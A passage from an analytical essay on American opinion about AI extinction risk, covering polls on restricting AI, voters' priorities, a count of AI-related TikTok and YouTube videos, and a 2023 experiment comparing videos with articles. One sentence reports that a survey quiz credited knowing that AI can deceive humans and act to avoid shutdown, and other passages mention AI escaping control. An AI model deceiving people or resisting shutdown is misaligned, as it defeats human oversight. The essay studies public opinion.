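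It is less clear why liberals moved. People may take cues from whoever is in the White House. Rutgers reports that in late 2024, before Trump returned to office, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans, and that attitudes have since shifted along party lines. Trump has treated AI as a race to win and has dismissed talk of extinction, which could have made his opponents more suspicious of AI and kept his supporters calm. But liberals may also have had other reasons to distrust AI, and a trend between two dates can't separate these causes or show how much of the rise came after 8 September.

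Earlier polls had found Republicans slightly more concerned about AI than Democrats, but respondents had to choose among threats, and Democrats often chose climate change. A question about AI alone better measures each party's concern.

Age made a bigger difference than politics in 2023. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Young adults also spend a lot of time on TikTok and similar apps, but the videos they see there may not explain the gap. The same surveys found that older Americans were less concerned about human extinction in general, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with AI. Job worries could also account for some of it, since *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, found Gen Z the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs.

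Opinion seems to differ less between men and women than between the young and the old. The Politico poll found concern among both sexes and across age groups, according to The Express Tribune.

People who know more about AI do not seem less worried about it. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% overall. Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day were worried about this, close to the 50% of all Americans. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending humanity, compared with 41% overall. These results suggest that fear of AI is not limited to people unfamiliar with it. They don't show that learning about AI causes worry, because people who are already worried may read and watch more about it, and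 those who claim to know a great deal may have learned it from alarming videos.

### Misuse or machines acting alone

The argument that superintelligence could end humanity is about AI systems that pursue their own goals, but 52% of Americans in a Quinnipiac University poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity. Another 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so, 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

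Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival, but its question didn't specify how AI might threaten it. People could answer "very concerned" because they feared that terrorists would use a chatbot to design a virus, or because they feared that a superintelligent system would escape human control. Even if all of the 33% who feared AI agents more were among the 73%, they would make up only 45% of that group. So most people who were concerned about survival did not name autonomous AI as their greater fear.

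But respondents had to choose one danger, and people can fear both. Carol might choose misuse because she has seen criminals use new technology all her life and has never seen a computer act on its own. She could still think AI agents are dangerous. CBS News asked about that danger without a competing option and found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

The two results suggest that viewers are mostly open to the idea that AI could do harm without a human villain, but that most of them think of other dangers first. If viewers hear only that AI could kill everyone in a video about superintelligence, many may picture a human attacker, and asking them afterwards whether they are concerned would not reveal the misunderstanding.

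### Outside the United States

Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* covers 32 countries and finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America are more nervous. It measures general feelings about the technology, not belief in extinction. People may be nervous because of deepfakes or the threat to their jobs, and people who are excited about AI may still think it could end badly. The survey can't show whether Americans fear for human survival more than other people do, but it suggests that a mood found in American polls may not be shared everywhere.

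YouGov's lists of extinction threats allow a closer comparison with Britain. In mid-2023, 17% of people in Britain picked AI, and in August 2025, 16% of Americans did. The surveys were two years apart and predate the events of September 2026, but they don't suggest that Americans were unusually likely to see AI as a cause of extinction.

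## Support for restrictions and the low rank of AI among voters' priorities

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but few rank AI among the issues they care about most. None of the polls behind these findings showed respondents a video, so they measure the opinions people have before watching a short video, not the effect of watching one.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, along with a national survey. Fortune (2025) reported that the public generally agreed with the call. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of American adults think companies should never develop superhuman AI, or should wait until it is provably safe and controllable.

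The consulting firm Bryson Gillette conducted the survey of 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, which does not account for weighting.

Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which amounts to superintelligence. The second description also said that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

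The answers on how to develop each kind of AI were as follows:

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Answers that Bryson Gillette labels "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 64% therefore combines two groups, which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported separately. Fewer than a third of Americans wanted a permanent ban. The other 34% set a condition. Someone who thinks AI companies will demonstrate safety within a year could choose that answer, and so could someone who thinks nobody ever will.

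A campaigning organisation can bias a survey through the background information it gives respondents or the way it describes the results. The background may have mattered less than expected. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an experiment by the research group Clearer Thinking in which 200 people read one-sentence definitions of 16 AI worries and 203 people also read longer descriptions with examples. The longer text raised average concern by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that chance could explain. But everyone read at least a definition, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered without any background.

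The Future of Life Institute's description of the results is a bigger problem. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in the announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", even the 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and the 16% whose answers were ambiguous.

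Another question in the same survey contradicts Tegmark's claim. Among respondents who scored low on a quiz about what AI can already do, 39% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. Low scorers made up 15% of the sample, so these supporters alone were about 6% of all respondents.

That question asked people to rate several approaches separately, so they could support rules that conflict. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support, and regulating AI like pharmaceuticals had about the same. An immediate pause until developers prove safety had 64%. Regulating AI like software, which faces much lighter rules than medicine, was more popular than the pause. At least 37% of respondents must therefore have supported regulating AI both like medicine and like software. Some people probably agreed with anything that sounded responsible.

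The Future of Life Institute emphasises that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among people who scored high on a quiz about AI, 72% wanted superhuman AI to be developed never or only once it is safe, compared with 49% of those who scored low. But the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so people who had heard alarming news about AI were more likely to score well. Respondents who called their own knowledge advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development than most.

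### Slowing down or stopping

The Institute encouraged independent researchers to run more surveys like its own. By September 2026, several pollsters that were not running a campaign had asked about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the AP-NORC poll, which surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel. The table also includes the Politico poll, as reported by The Express Tribune.

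| Poll | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, about a quarter about right, 8% too slow |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Four options for US AI companies | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

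In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, but only 30% wanted them to stop. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Politico's question had no option for slowing down, and 48% chose a pause, though some of them would probably have preferred a slowdown. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute asked about a pause without comparing it to other options, and 64% were in favour.

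The form of the question is a better explanation for the Institute's higher figure than a change in opinion. A change in opinion is unlikely to be the reason because the later polls followed a month of alarming news that should have made people more cautious. The polls also asked about different subjects, and a person can oppose building superintelligence and still want better chatbots.

These polls support the Institute's broad claim that most Americans are unhappy with the current pace. They don't show majority support for a halt when respondents can also choose a slowdown.

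Support for rules is higher still. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. Most respondents wanted development to slow down anyway, so to them a slowdown was a benefit, though the wording seems to present it as a drawback.

A Fox News poll is a better test because its question named something that Americans might lose. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages potential risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. This suggests that competition with China doesn't change most voters' minds, although few people will reject anything called "careful". The Associated Press reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 thought it highly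 important for the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

Americans already held these views before the warnings of September 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found in April 2025 that 69% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March 2026, 65% of 1,330 adult citizens said the government had done too little. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered, though the institute also has a policy agenda.

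Fewer Republicans than Democrats want restrictions, but many do. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. Annenberg found that 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the government had done too little. The gap was smaller on whether to pause. Landymore reports that 58% of Kamala Harris's voters wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue, compared with 44% and 40% of Donald Trump's voters.

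### Expecting extinction without making it a priority

The strongest evidence that AI ranks low among voters' priorities is a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

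A voter who ranked AI third would be counted among the 25%, so "don't care" goes too far. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in a Fox News poll two weeks earlier thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The two results are compatible because the polls used different formats, and voters who rate one problem at a time don't have to choose among them.

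Belief in extinction was also only weakly related to priority in The Argument's numbers. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% did so without naming AI as a top issue, then about 2% did both, which is about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 out of 27). Among everyone else, about 5% named AI (4 out of 73). Because of rounding, the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%, but even at 11%, nearly nine in ten of those who expected extinction would have put two other issues first. A video could therefore convince viewers that AI is likely to kill everyone and still leave their voting priorities almost unchanged.

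By the same arithmetic, about two thirds of the voters who named AI as a top issue did not think extinction was likely, so they must have had other reasons to care about AI.

### Superintelligence among other AI worries

Clearer Thinking's study suggests what those reasons might be. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans from an online recruitment platform to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, and job losses fourth. Superintelligence ranked 13th, ahead of only low-quality AI content, relationships with AI, and the suffering of AI systems themselves.

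The rank understates how important superintelligence was to people. Superintelligence and every other worry except AI suffering had average ratings above 2, or "somewhat concerned". The worries below the top three were rated close together, and Travis M. warns against reading much into the order of items whose margins of error overlap. But the data show that people were more concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control than about superintelligence.

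The definitions may have lowered the rating for superintelligence. The study called it a "hypothetical scenario" that could "potentially" harm humanity, but described scams with familiar examples such as a faked voice on the phone. It also listed autonomous weapons and the gradual handover of control to AI as separate worries, which came sixth and seventh. Someone afraid of losing control to machines could express that fear without rating superintelligence highly.

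People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others too. The average correlation between two worries was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A high rating for superintelligence may therefore reflect general unease about AI more than a specific belief about machines that outthink humans. Such unease could make a viewer receptive to a video about extinction, but perhaps just as receptive to one about deepfakes.

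### Why so few voters put AI first

One possible explanation is that voters tell pollsters extinction is likely without having thought about it before or intending to do anything about it. The weak link between expecting extinction and naming AI as a top issue fits this explanation, and the Institute's respondents who backed conflicting rules were probably not thinking very hard either. But careless answers could account for only part of a figure as high as 27%, even in the opt-in sample where 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station.

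Jain favours a different explanation, that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Clearer Thinking similarly found that 43% of its participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about the effects on themselves.

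AI seems to rank low more because the threat is distant from voters' experience than because they think it is far in the future. About half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents (49%) expected someone to develop superhuman AI within five years. Voters who think extinction is decades away might reasonably leave it for a later election. That can't be the main reason AI ranks low if many voters expect superintelligence so soon, unless they also expect a long delay between its arrival and any catastrophe.

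Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. Opinion on AI could shift as suddenly. The comparison is limited because extinction would leave no voters to react. A smaller disaster would have to convince people of the danger first, and Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a more important issue to the public.

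Voters may also feel powerless. In the Institute's survey, 67% expected companies to develop superhuman AI and only 23% expected something to prevent it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. The AP-NORC poll found that 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better and 21% trusted the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. People who see no difference between the candidates on AI have little reason to base their vote on it, even if AI frightens them.

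None of those polls asked whether people ranked AI low because they felt powerless, so this explanation is a guess. The Institute's survey gives it some support. About one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact.

The simplest explanation is that voters have more urgent problems. Carol, the invented bus driver, ranked prices and health care first and AI ninth. If a series of videos raised her estimate of the chance of extinction from 3% to 60%, AI might rise to third on her list, but she would still have to pay for groceries and prescriptions every month. Her answer to The Argument's question would still be counted the same way, even though her opinion had changed enormously.

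These explanations can all be true of different people, and they predict different things. If the danger feels theoretical, a serious incident should make AI a higher priority. If voters feel powerless, a candidate with a credible plan should raise its priority more than an incident would. If other problems seem more pressing, AI might rank higher when prices fall. People who answered without much thought might not change their ranking in any of these cases.

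### The November 2026 elections

The summer's incidents and the September warnings came after The Argument's poll, so the midterm elections could have shown whether they made AI a higher priority, but voters' top issue was the economy. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. Most were worried about the cost of petrol and groceries. NBC's exit polls also found voters most concerned about economics (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*).

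The leading answers show that AI did not become a top national issue, but not whether its importance to voters rose from a very low level. If the economy and democracy made up about 70% of the answers, all other issues made up the remaining 30%. The share naming AI could have doubled or tripled since June and still been far behind. The November results also can't be compared directly with The Argument's 6%, because an issue is less likely to be named when respondents can choose only one instead of two.

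The signs are clearer that one part of the AI debate, the dispute over data centres, now matters in elections. These buildings full of computers that run AI systems played a prominent role in several major races, according to the Associated Press. Exit polls by CBS News (2026) found that they were an issue in Ohio's Senate race, where voters who opposed building them in their own community backed the winner, the Democrat Sherrod Brown. The polls don't show that the issue won Brown those votes, since Democrats are more wary of AI in general and many of these voters may have supported the party anyway.

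Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of concern about extinction, because voters can object to noise and higher electricity bills without having any opinion about superintelligence. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them, while only 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs.

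## What 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos say about AI

None of the polls so far recorded which videos about AI their respondents had already seen. *Memes > Doom*, published in June 2026 in political scientist Andy Hall's newsletter Free Systems, looks at which videos were available. Hall's team collected about 25,000 videos about AI posted on TikTok and YouTube in 2026, with more than 2 billion views in total. The sample includes both short clips and long YouTube videos, and the post doesn't report results for them separately.

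### How the count worked

The team searched for videos using keywords linked to positive or negative views of AI and transcribed them with Whisper, a speech-recognition program. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then classified the videos in several passes. They first filtered out irrelevant videos and recorded whether the rest embraced or resisted AI. They then repeated the check more strictly and added confidence scores, because the team preferred dropping a doubtful video to mislabeling it. Finally, they assigned each video a topic from a fixed list. The team set the confidence threshold using samples that people had checked by hand.

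The team weighted topics by views, so one video with a million views counts as much as a thousand videos with a thousand views each.

Videos that embrace AI outnumbered videos that resist it by about 3 to 1. Free Systems calls their makers "adopters" and "resisters", because many of the supposedly positive videos just show someone using AI without arguing for it. For each side, the table gives the share of views that went to each topic.

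| Adopters' topics | Share | Resisters' topics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job loss | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| Companionship | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

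The adopters' shares add up to 96% and the resisters' to only 81%. The post doesn't explain what the remaining videos are about.

Adopters post dancing pandas, tips for job hunters and AI edits of *Game of Thrones*. The best-organised resisters are artists, who share hashtags such as #stopAIart, encourage people to commission human artists and coordinate requests to remove AI content. Videos about deepfakes include advice on spotting scammers. One clip about energy use included the claim that ChatGPT was killing polar bears and penguins. People who post about job loss often blame someone by name, such as Mark Zuckerberg, and on TikTok they focus more on manual and service work than on the office jobs that AI companies warn about.

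Existential risk comes behind more familiar harms here, as it did in Clearer Thinking's survey.

### Existential risk's share of the whole

Free Systems doesn't give existential risk's share of all the videos, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If there are three adopting videos for every resisting one, resisters account for a quarter of the total. Existential risk has 8% of that quarter:

0.08 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.02, or 2%

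So about 2% of views went to videos about existential risk. By the same method, memes got 32%. Scientific breakthroughs, which AI companies like to talk about, got less than 1%.

The estimate depends on three assumptions. The first is that adopting and resisting videos are equally popular on average, because the 3-to-1 ratio seems to count videos, while the 8% is a share of views. If adopting videos had only twice as many total views as resisting ones, existential risk's share would be 2.7%. If they had five times as many, it would be 1.3%. The second is that every video takes a side. If a third of all views went to neutral videos, none of them about existential risk, the share would again be 1.3%. The third is that each video has one topic, so a video about job loss that ends with a warning about extinction counts only as job loss. The true figure for this sample is probably between 1% and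 3%. It is a share of views of AI videos, and most of what people watch on TikTok isn't about AI.

A few popular videos could also change the result. Existential risk drew 2% of the 2 billion views, or 40 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) mentions a YouTube video about an AI safety experiment that drew 10 million views. One more video that size would have raised existential risk from 8% of the resisters' views to almost 10%, still behind job loss.

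### What the existential-risk videos contain

Many of the most popular videos show well-known scientists giving their opinions, or summarise those opinions. Free Systems gives the example of a YouTube video titled "Godfather of AI: We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!", which features Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Other videos react to news about new models. One TikTok clip about Anthropic's Mythos, a model reputed to be too dangerous to release, used footage of Ultron, the robot in the Marvel films who tries to wipe out humanity. Some videos interpret AI in religious terms, including one that warned that AI "can be very demonic".

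Free Systems concludes that these warnings mostly originate with the same experts and campaigners who dominate the debate elsewhere. Some of this is deliberate. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that AI safety groups now pay creators to cover the subject.

The category is broader than existential risk as defined earlier. The Mythos clip warned about what would happen if the model fell into the wrong hands, but human misuse is already the greater worry for most Americans. A viewer could also finish an interview with Hinton knowing that a famous scientist is frightened but not why. So the 2% probably overstates how often people see an explanation of why superintelligence might be dangerous.

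### Problems with the sample and the labels

The post doesn't list its search keywords, so readers can't check whether the positive ones were more common or more popular, which would skew the 3-to-1 ratio. The search could also have missed relevant videos that didn't match any keyword, such as a calm explanation of superintelligence that used no emotional language, or a video of an AI-generated panda whose creator never mentioned AI.

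Search tools can also return inconsistent results. Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, ran identical searches through YouTube's official data tool every five days for 12 weeks. The topics were all past events, such as Brexit and the 2014 World Cup, so the results should have barely changed, but on some topics the first and last searches shared fewer than half their videos. The tool also returned shorter and better-liked videos more consistently. Free Systems doesn't say how it searched, and Efstratiou didn't test TikTok. A preference for popular videos would distort Free Systems' results less than those of most studies, because weighting by views already gives unpopular videos almost no influence.

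The accuracy of the labels is hard to judge. The team checked samples by hand but doesn't report how many videos it checked or how often the models were wrong. Many meme clips have music and no speech, so a transcript would reveal little about them, and the post doesn't explain how the models labeled these clips.

### Is a dancing panda good news for AI?

The most important decision was to count memes as adoption. One reader objected in a comment under the post that making a video with AI is different from having a good opinion of AI. Someone could use an AI video generator to mock AI.

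Viewers don't all enjoy these clips either. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase "AI slop", a term for cheap, mass-produced AI content. People complained about distorted bodies, nonsensical plots and a great deal of cruelty to cartoonish animals, though some found the clips entertaining. The study shows that a meme can put people off AI, but it can't show how common each reaction is, because people who write "AI slop" are more likely to dislike such content already.

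If memes make up 43% of adopting content, removing them lowers the ratio of adopting to resisting content from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 (3 × 0.57). Existential risk's share of the remaining content rises from 2% to 3%.

Hall had already argued that the backlash against AI was weaker than it looked. A month before the study, Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) quoted a post in which he wrote that it's "a big leap from negative sentiment to meaningful political action" and predicted a real backlash only once people blamed AI for a rise in unemployment of about 2 percentage points. Counting memes as adoption favours the view he already held. That doesn't make the count wrong, but the figures without memes deserve as much attention.

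### What a view measures

Since 31 March 2025, YouTube has counted a view every time a Short starts or replays, with no minimum watch time. TikTok and Instagram also count a view when a video starts playing, according to Engadget's *YouTube is changing how it calculates views for Shorts*. If Carol, the invented bus driver, flicks past a panda video after half a second, that counts as a view, and if the video loops three times while she answers the door, YouTube may count three more.

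Platforms also partly choose what people watch. eWEEK's *AI Conquers YouTube* reports a test in which researchers opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 videos they were shown were AI-generated. The account had no history, so YouTube couldn't have based these choices on past viewing. Platforms also pay creators for popular videos, and AI makes videos cheap to produce. Another reader of the Free Systems post suggested that the 3-to-1 ratio might therefore reflect what earns creators money more than how the public feels.

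Counting views could also understate how much attention existential risk gets. An interview with Hinton usually runs much longer than a meme. Suppose the average viewer watched a meme for 15 seconds and a video about existential risk for four minutes. Memes got 16 times the views, so people would have spent the same total time on each. These watch times are invented, and the post doesn't report real ones, but they show how a topic with 2% of views could take up far more than 2% of viewing time. Most of that extra time would go to long videos, though, so campaigners could learn little from it about one-minute clips.

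The study also leaves out the audience's reactions. The same reader pointed out that a video with 2 million views and a comment section full of complaints about slop gets the same label as one that people loved. An earlier study of YouTube videos, *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), found that videos about creative and entertaining uses of AI tended to get more views, likes and comments. The likes suggest that at least some viewers enjoy this material. The number of comments is weaker evidence of enjoyment, because angry people comment too.

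So the 3-to-1 ratio doesn't contradict polls in which most Americans are wary of AI, because Carol can laugh at the pandas and still be worried.

The balance may have changed since June. The study came out before most of the summer's incidents and before Jacob Coxon's resignation post. According to figures in Fortune (2026), that post drew more than 16 times as many views as a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. A study of TikTok and YouTube wouldn't include either post, but video creators tend to follow the news. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for the autumn, but a repeat would probably find more about extinction.

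### How many people get news this way

Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 59% of American adults got news from social media at least sometimes, up from 53% a year earlier, and that 20% regularly got news on TikTok, up from 3% in 2020. Pew surveyed 5,166 adults in late August 2026. In another 2026 survey, covering many countries, 30% of people called social media and video networks their main source of news, up from 22% five years before (Press Gazette, 2026).

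Age makes a very large difference on TikTok and a smaller one on YouTube:

| Regularly get news on | All US adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 34% | 39% | 26% |
| Instagram | 23% | 43% | 8% |
| TikTok | 20% | 39% | 4% |

TikTok may have stopped growing as a news source among the young. *TikTok Just Beat YouTube and Instagram as the Top News Source* (Small, 2025) gives Pew's 2025 figure for 18- to 29-year-olds as 43%, down four points, though a fall of that size could be chance in a group that size. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to get news from TikTok and Instagram. A campaign on those apps would therefore mostly reach young people and Democrats, who were already more worried about AI than others, and would miss most people over 65.

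People who get news on an app don't always watch short clips. The Reuters Institute's *From broadcast news to streaming and platforms* (2026), which draws on a survey of many countries, found that 55% of people who watch news videos on TikTok watch ones under two minutes long, while 18% watch ones of 6 to 20 minutes. On YouTube, 35% watch news videos of 6 to 20 minutes and 23% watch longer ones.

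People also come across news differently on the two platforms: 54% of TikTok news users mostly see it while they are there for other reasons, while 55% of YouTube news users go looking for it. A short clip can therefore reach people who would never search for a video about superintelligence. That is its main attraction for campaigners, although these viewers also have the least reason to keep watching.

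Even regular users may rarely see videos about existential risk. If 2% of the views of AI videos went to that subject, someone who saw 100 AI videos picked at random in proportion to their views would see two about it on average and have a 13% chance of seeing none (0.98¹⁰⁰). Feeds aren't random, though, because the apps treat likes and shares as a sign that a person wants more of the same, as Li and Banks explain. A few users therefore probably see many warnings about extinction, while many others see none.

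## The 2023 experiment that compared videos with articles

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, which Alexia Georgiadis wrote for the Existential Risk Observatory in 2023, seems to be the earliest study to test directly whether videos about superintelligence change what people believe. Georgiadis gave 500 people either a video or an article about the danger and asked them the same questions before and after. On average, they thought extinction from AI was more likely afterwards, and videos changed their views more than articles did. But the study had no control group, and at least one of its three videos was far too long to count as short-form.

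### Ten surveys of 50 people

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch adults recruited through Prolific. Each survey showed its participants one video or article. The three videos were a CNN report titled "Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race", a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings, and "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E. (AI)" by the YouTube star PewDiePie. Four of the seven articles came from American outlets (CNBC, Salon, Vox and the Washington Post) and three from the Dutch newspapers AD and Trouw.

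The CNN video lasts 5 minutes and 51 seconds, which makes it long-form. Otto's summary doesn't give the lengths of the other two. The participants were paid to watch the videos, so they didn't come across them in a feed.

Before and after the item, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century and gave the probability, as a percentage, that AI would cause it in that time. Georgiadis counted people as more aware by the ranking measure if they added AI to their list or moved it higher. The lists Americans made before the item became the first wave of the Observatory's awareness series.

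### What changed

The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. By the ranking measure, an average of 40% of participants became more aware, with the share ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

"More aware" can describe a small change. Suppose Carol, the invented bus driver, watches the CNN report and then lists nuclear war, a pandemic and AI, dropping climate change. She would count as more aware even if she still put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. Most of the people in the 40% probably added AI to their list like this rather than moving it up, since only about 7% of the Americans had named it beforehand.

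Videos raised awareness by 4.8% more than articles, according to Otto, which appears to mean percentage points on the probability question. A simple calculation shows how large that difference is. Videos went to 150 people and articles to 350. If articles raised the average estimate by *a* points and videos by *a* + 4.8, then

0.7*a* + 0.3(*a* + 4.8) = 6.8

so *a* is about 5.4. Videos would then have raised estimates by about 10.2 points, nearly twice as much as articles.

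Women moved about 4.3 points more than men, and people with a bachelor's degree about 3 points more than people with other levels of education. The education result is weaker. Georgiadis compared people by age, gender, education, country and field of work. If none of these five mattered, there would still be about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test. The gender result passed a stricter 1% test.

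Participants did not become more likely to support military involvement in AI development. Support for a government role in regulating AI was widespread among those whose awareness rose, but many may have supported it already, as most Americans did in later polls.

### Why the rise may not be due to the videos

The questionnaire itself could have led people to add AI to their lists. Everyone had to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction before they saw the video or article, so they had already read about AI as a possible cause when they wrote their second list. Such prompts can affect answers, as Britons were about twice as likely to choose AI from YouGov's list as to name it unprompted. A control group that answered the same questions before and after a gardening video would have shown how many people add AI without seeing a video or article about it.

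Demand effects are also likely. Someone who watches a video called "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E" and then answers the question about extinction a second time can easily guess which way their answer is supposed to change.

Vasco Grilo, commenting on Otto's summary, criticised the study for recording an effect when a participant's probability estimate rose but no effect when it fell. Suppose 50 people answer carelessly, and the second time 15 happen to give a higher number, 15 a lower one and 20 the same one. The average wouldn't move, but the study would report that 30% had become more aware. Otto replied that the paper also reports average changes. The 6.8-point rise is an average change, so this flaw doesn't affect it. The flaw also matters little for the ranking measure, because so few people listed AI the first time that hardly anyone could have dropped it.

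Nobody surveyed the participants again. Otto says that in previous research about half of the measured effects tended to persist. If that held here, the rise would shrink from 6.8 points to 3.4, but the earlier research may not apply to a belief that most people had never considered before the survey.

### Were videos really better than articles?

Demand effects and the suggestive questionnaire are less of a problem for the comparison between videos and articles, because they could have affected both. But the videos and articles also differed in content and source. PewDiePie and the Washington Post presumably don't make the same case in the same tone, so the study can't separate the effect of watching a video from the effect of its content. Otto's summary also doesn't mention randomly assigning people to the ten surveys, so the groups may have differed from the start.

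The video and article groups also differed in nationality. The Dutch participants presumably read the three Dutch articles, so everyone who watched a video was American. If Dutch people are harder to alarm, articles would look less effective than they are. But nationality can't easily explain the whole gap. For the American articles to have worked as well as the videos, the Dutch articles would have had to lower estimates by about a point, which seems unlikely for articles that warn about AI.

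A bigger problem is that Georgiadis used only three videos, and one of them did unusually well. The 4.8-point difference passed the 1% test, so it is unlikely to be an accident of which people took part, but it could still be an accident of which videos were chosen.

With 50 people per item, the results for single items are imprecise. A result of 64% has a margin of error of 13 points. If all ten items had been equally effective, with a true figure of 40%, the results would typically have ranged by chance from about 29% to 51%. The lowest result, 26%, is just outside that range and could easily be due to chance. The highest, 64%, is hard to explain that way, so at least one item probably worked better than the rest.

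### The April 2023 follow-up

The Existential Risk Observatory ran a second study in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items. As in the first study, there were 50 people per item and no control group. The second study added a question asking participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The figures for the average estimate are rounded.

| Item | More aware (ranking) | Rise in average estimate | Rise in concern (0–10) |
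|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN video, Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time article, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time article, Barten and Yampolskiy | – | 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video, on the White House's response to AI | about 30% | 8 points | 0.7 |
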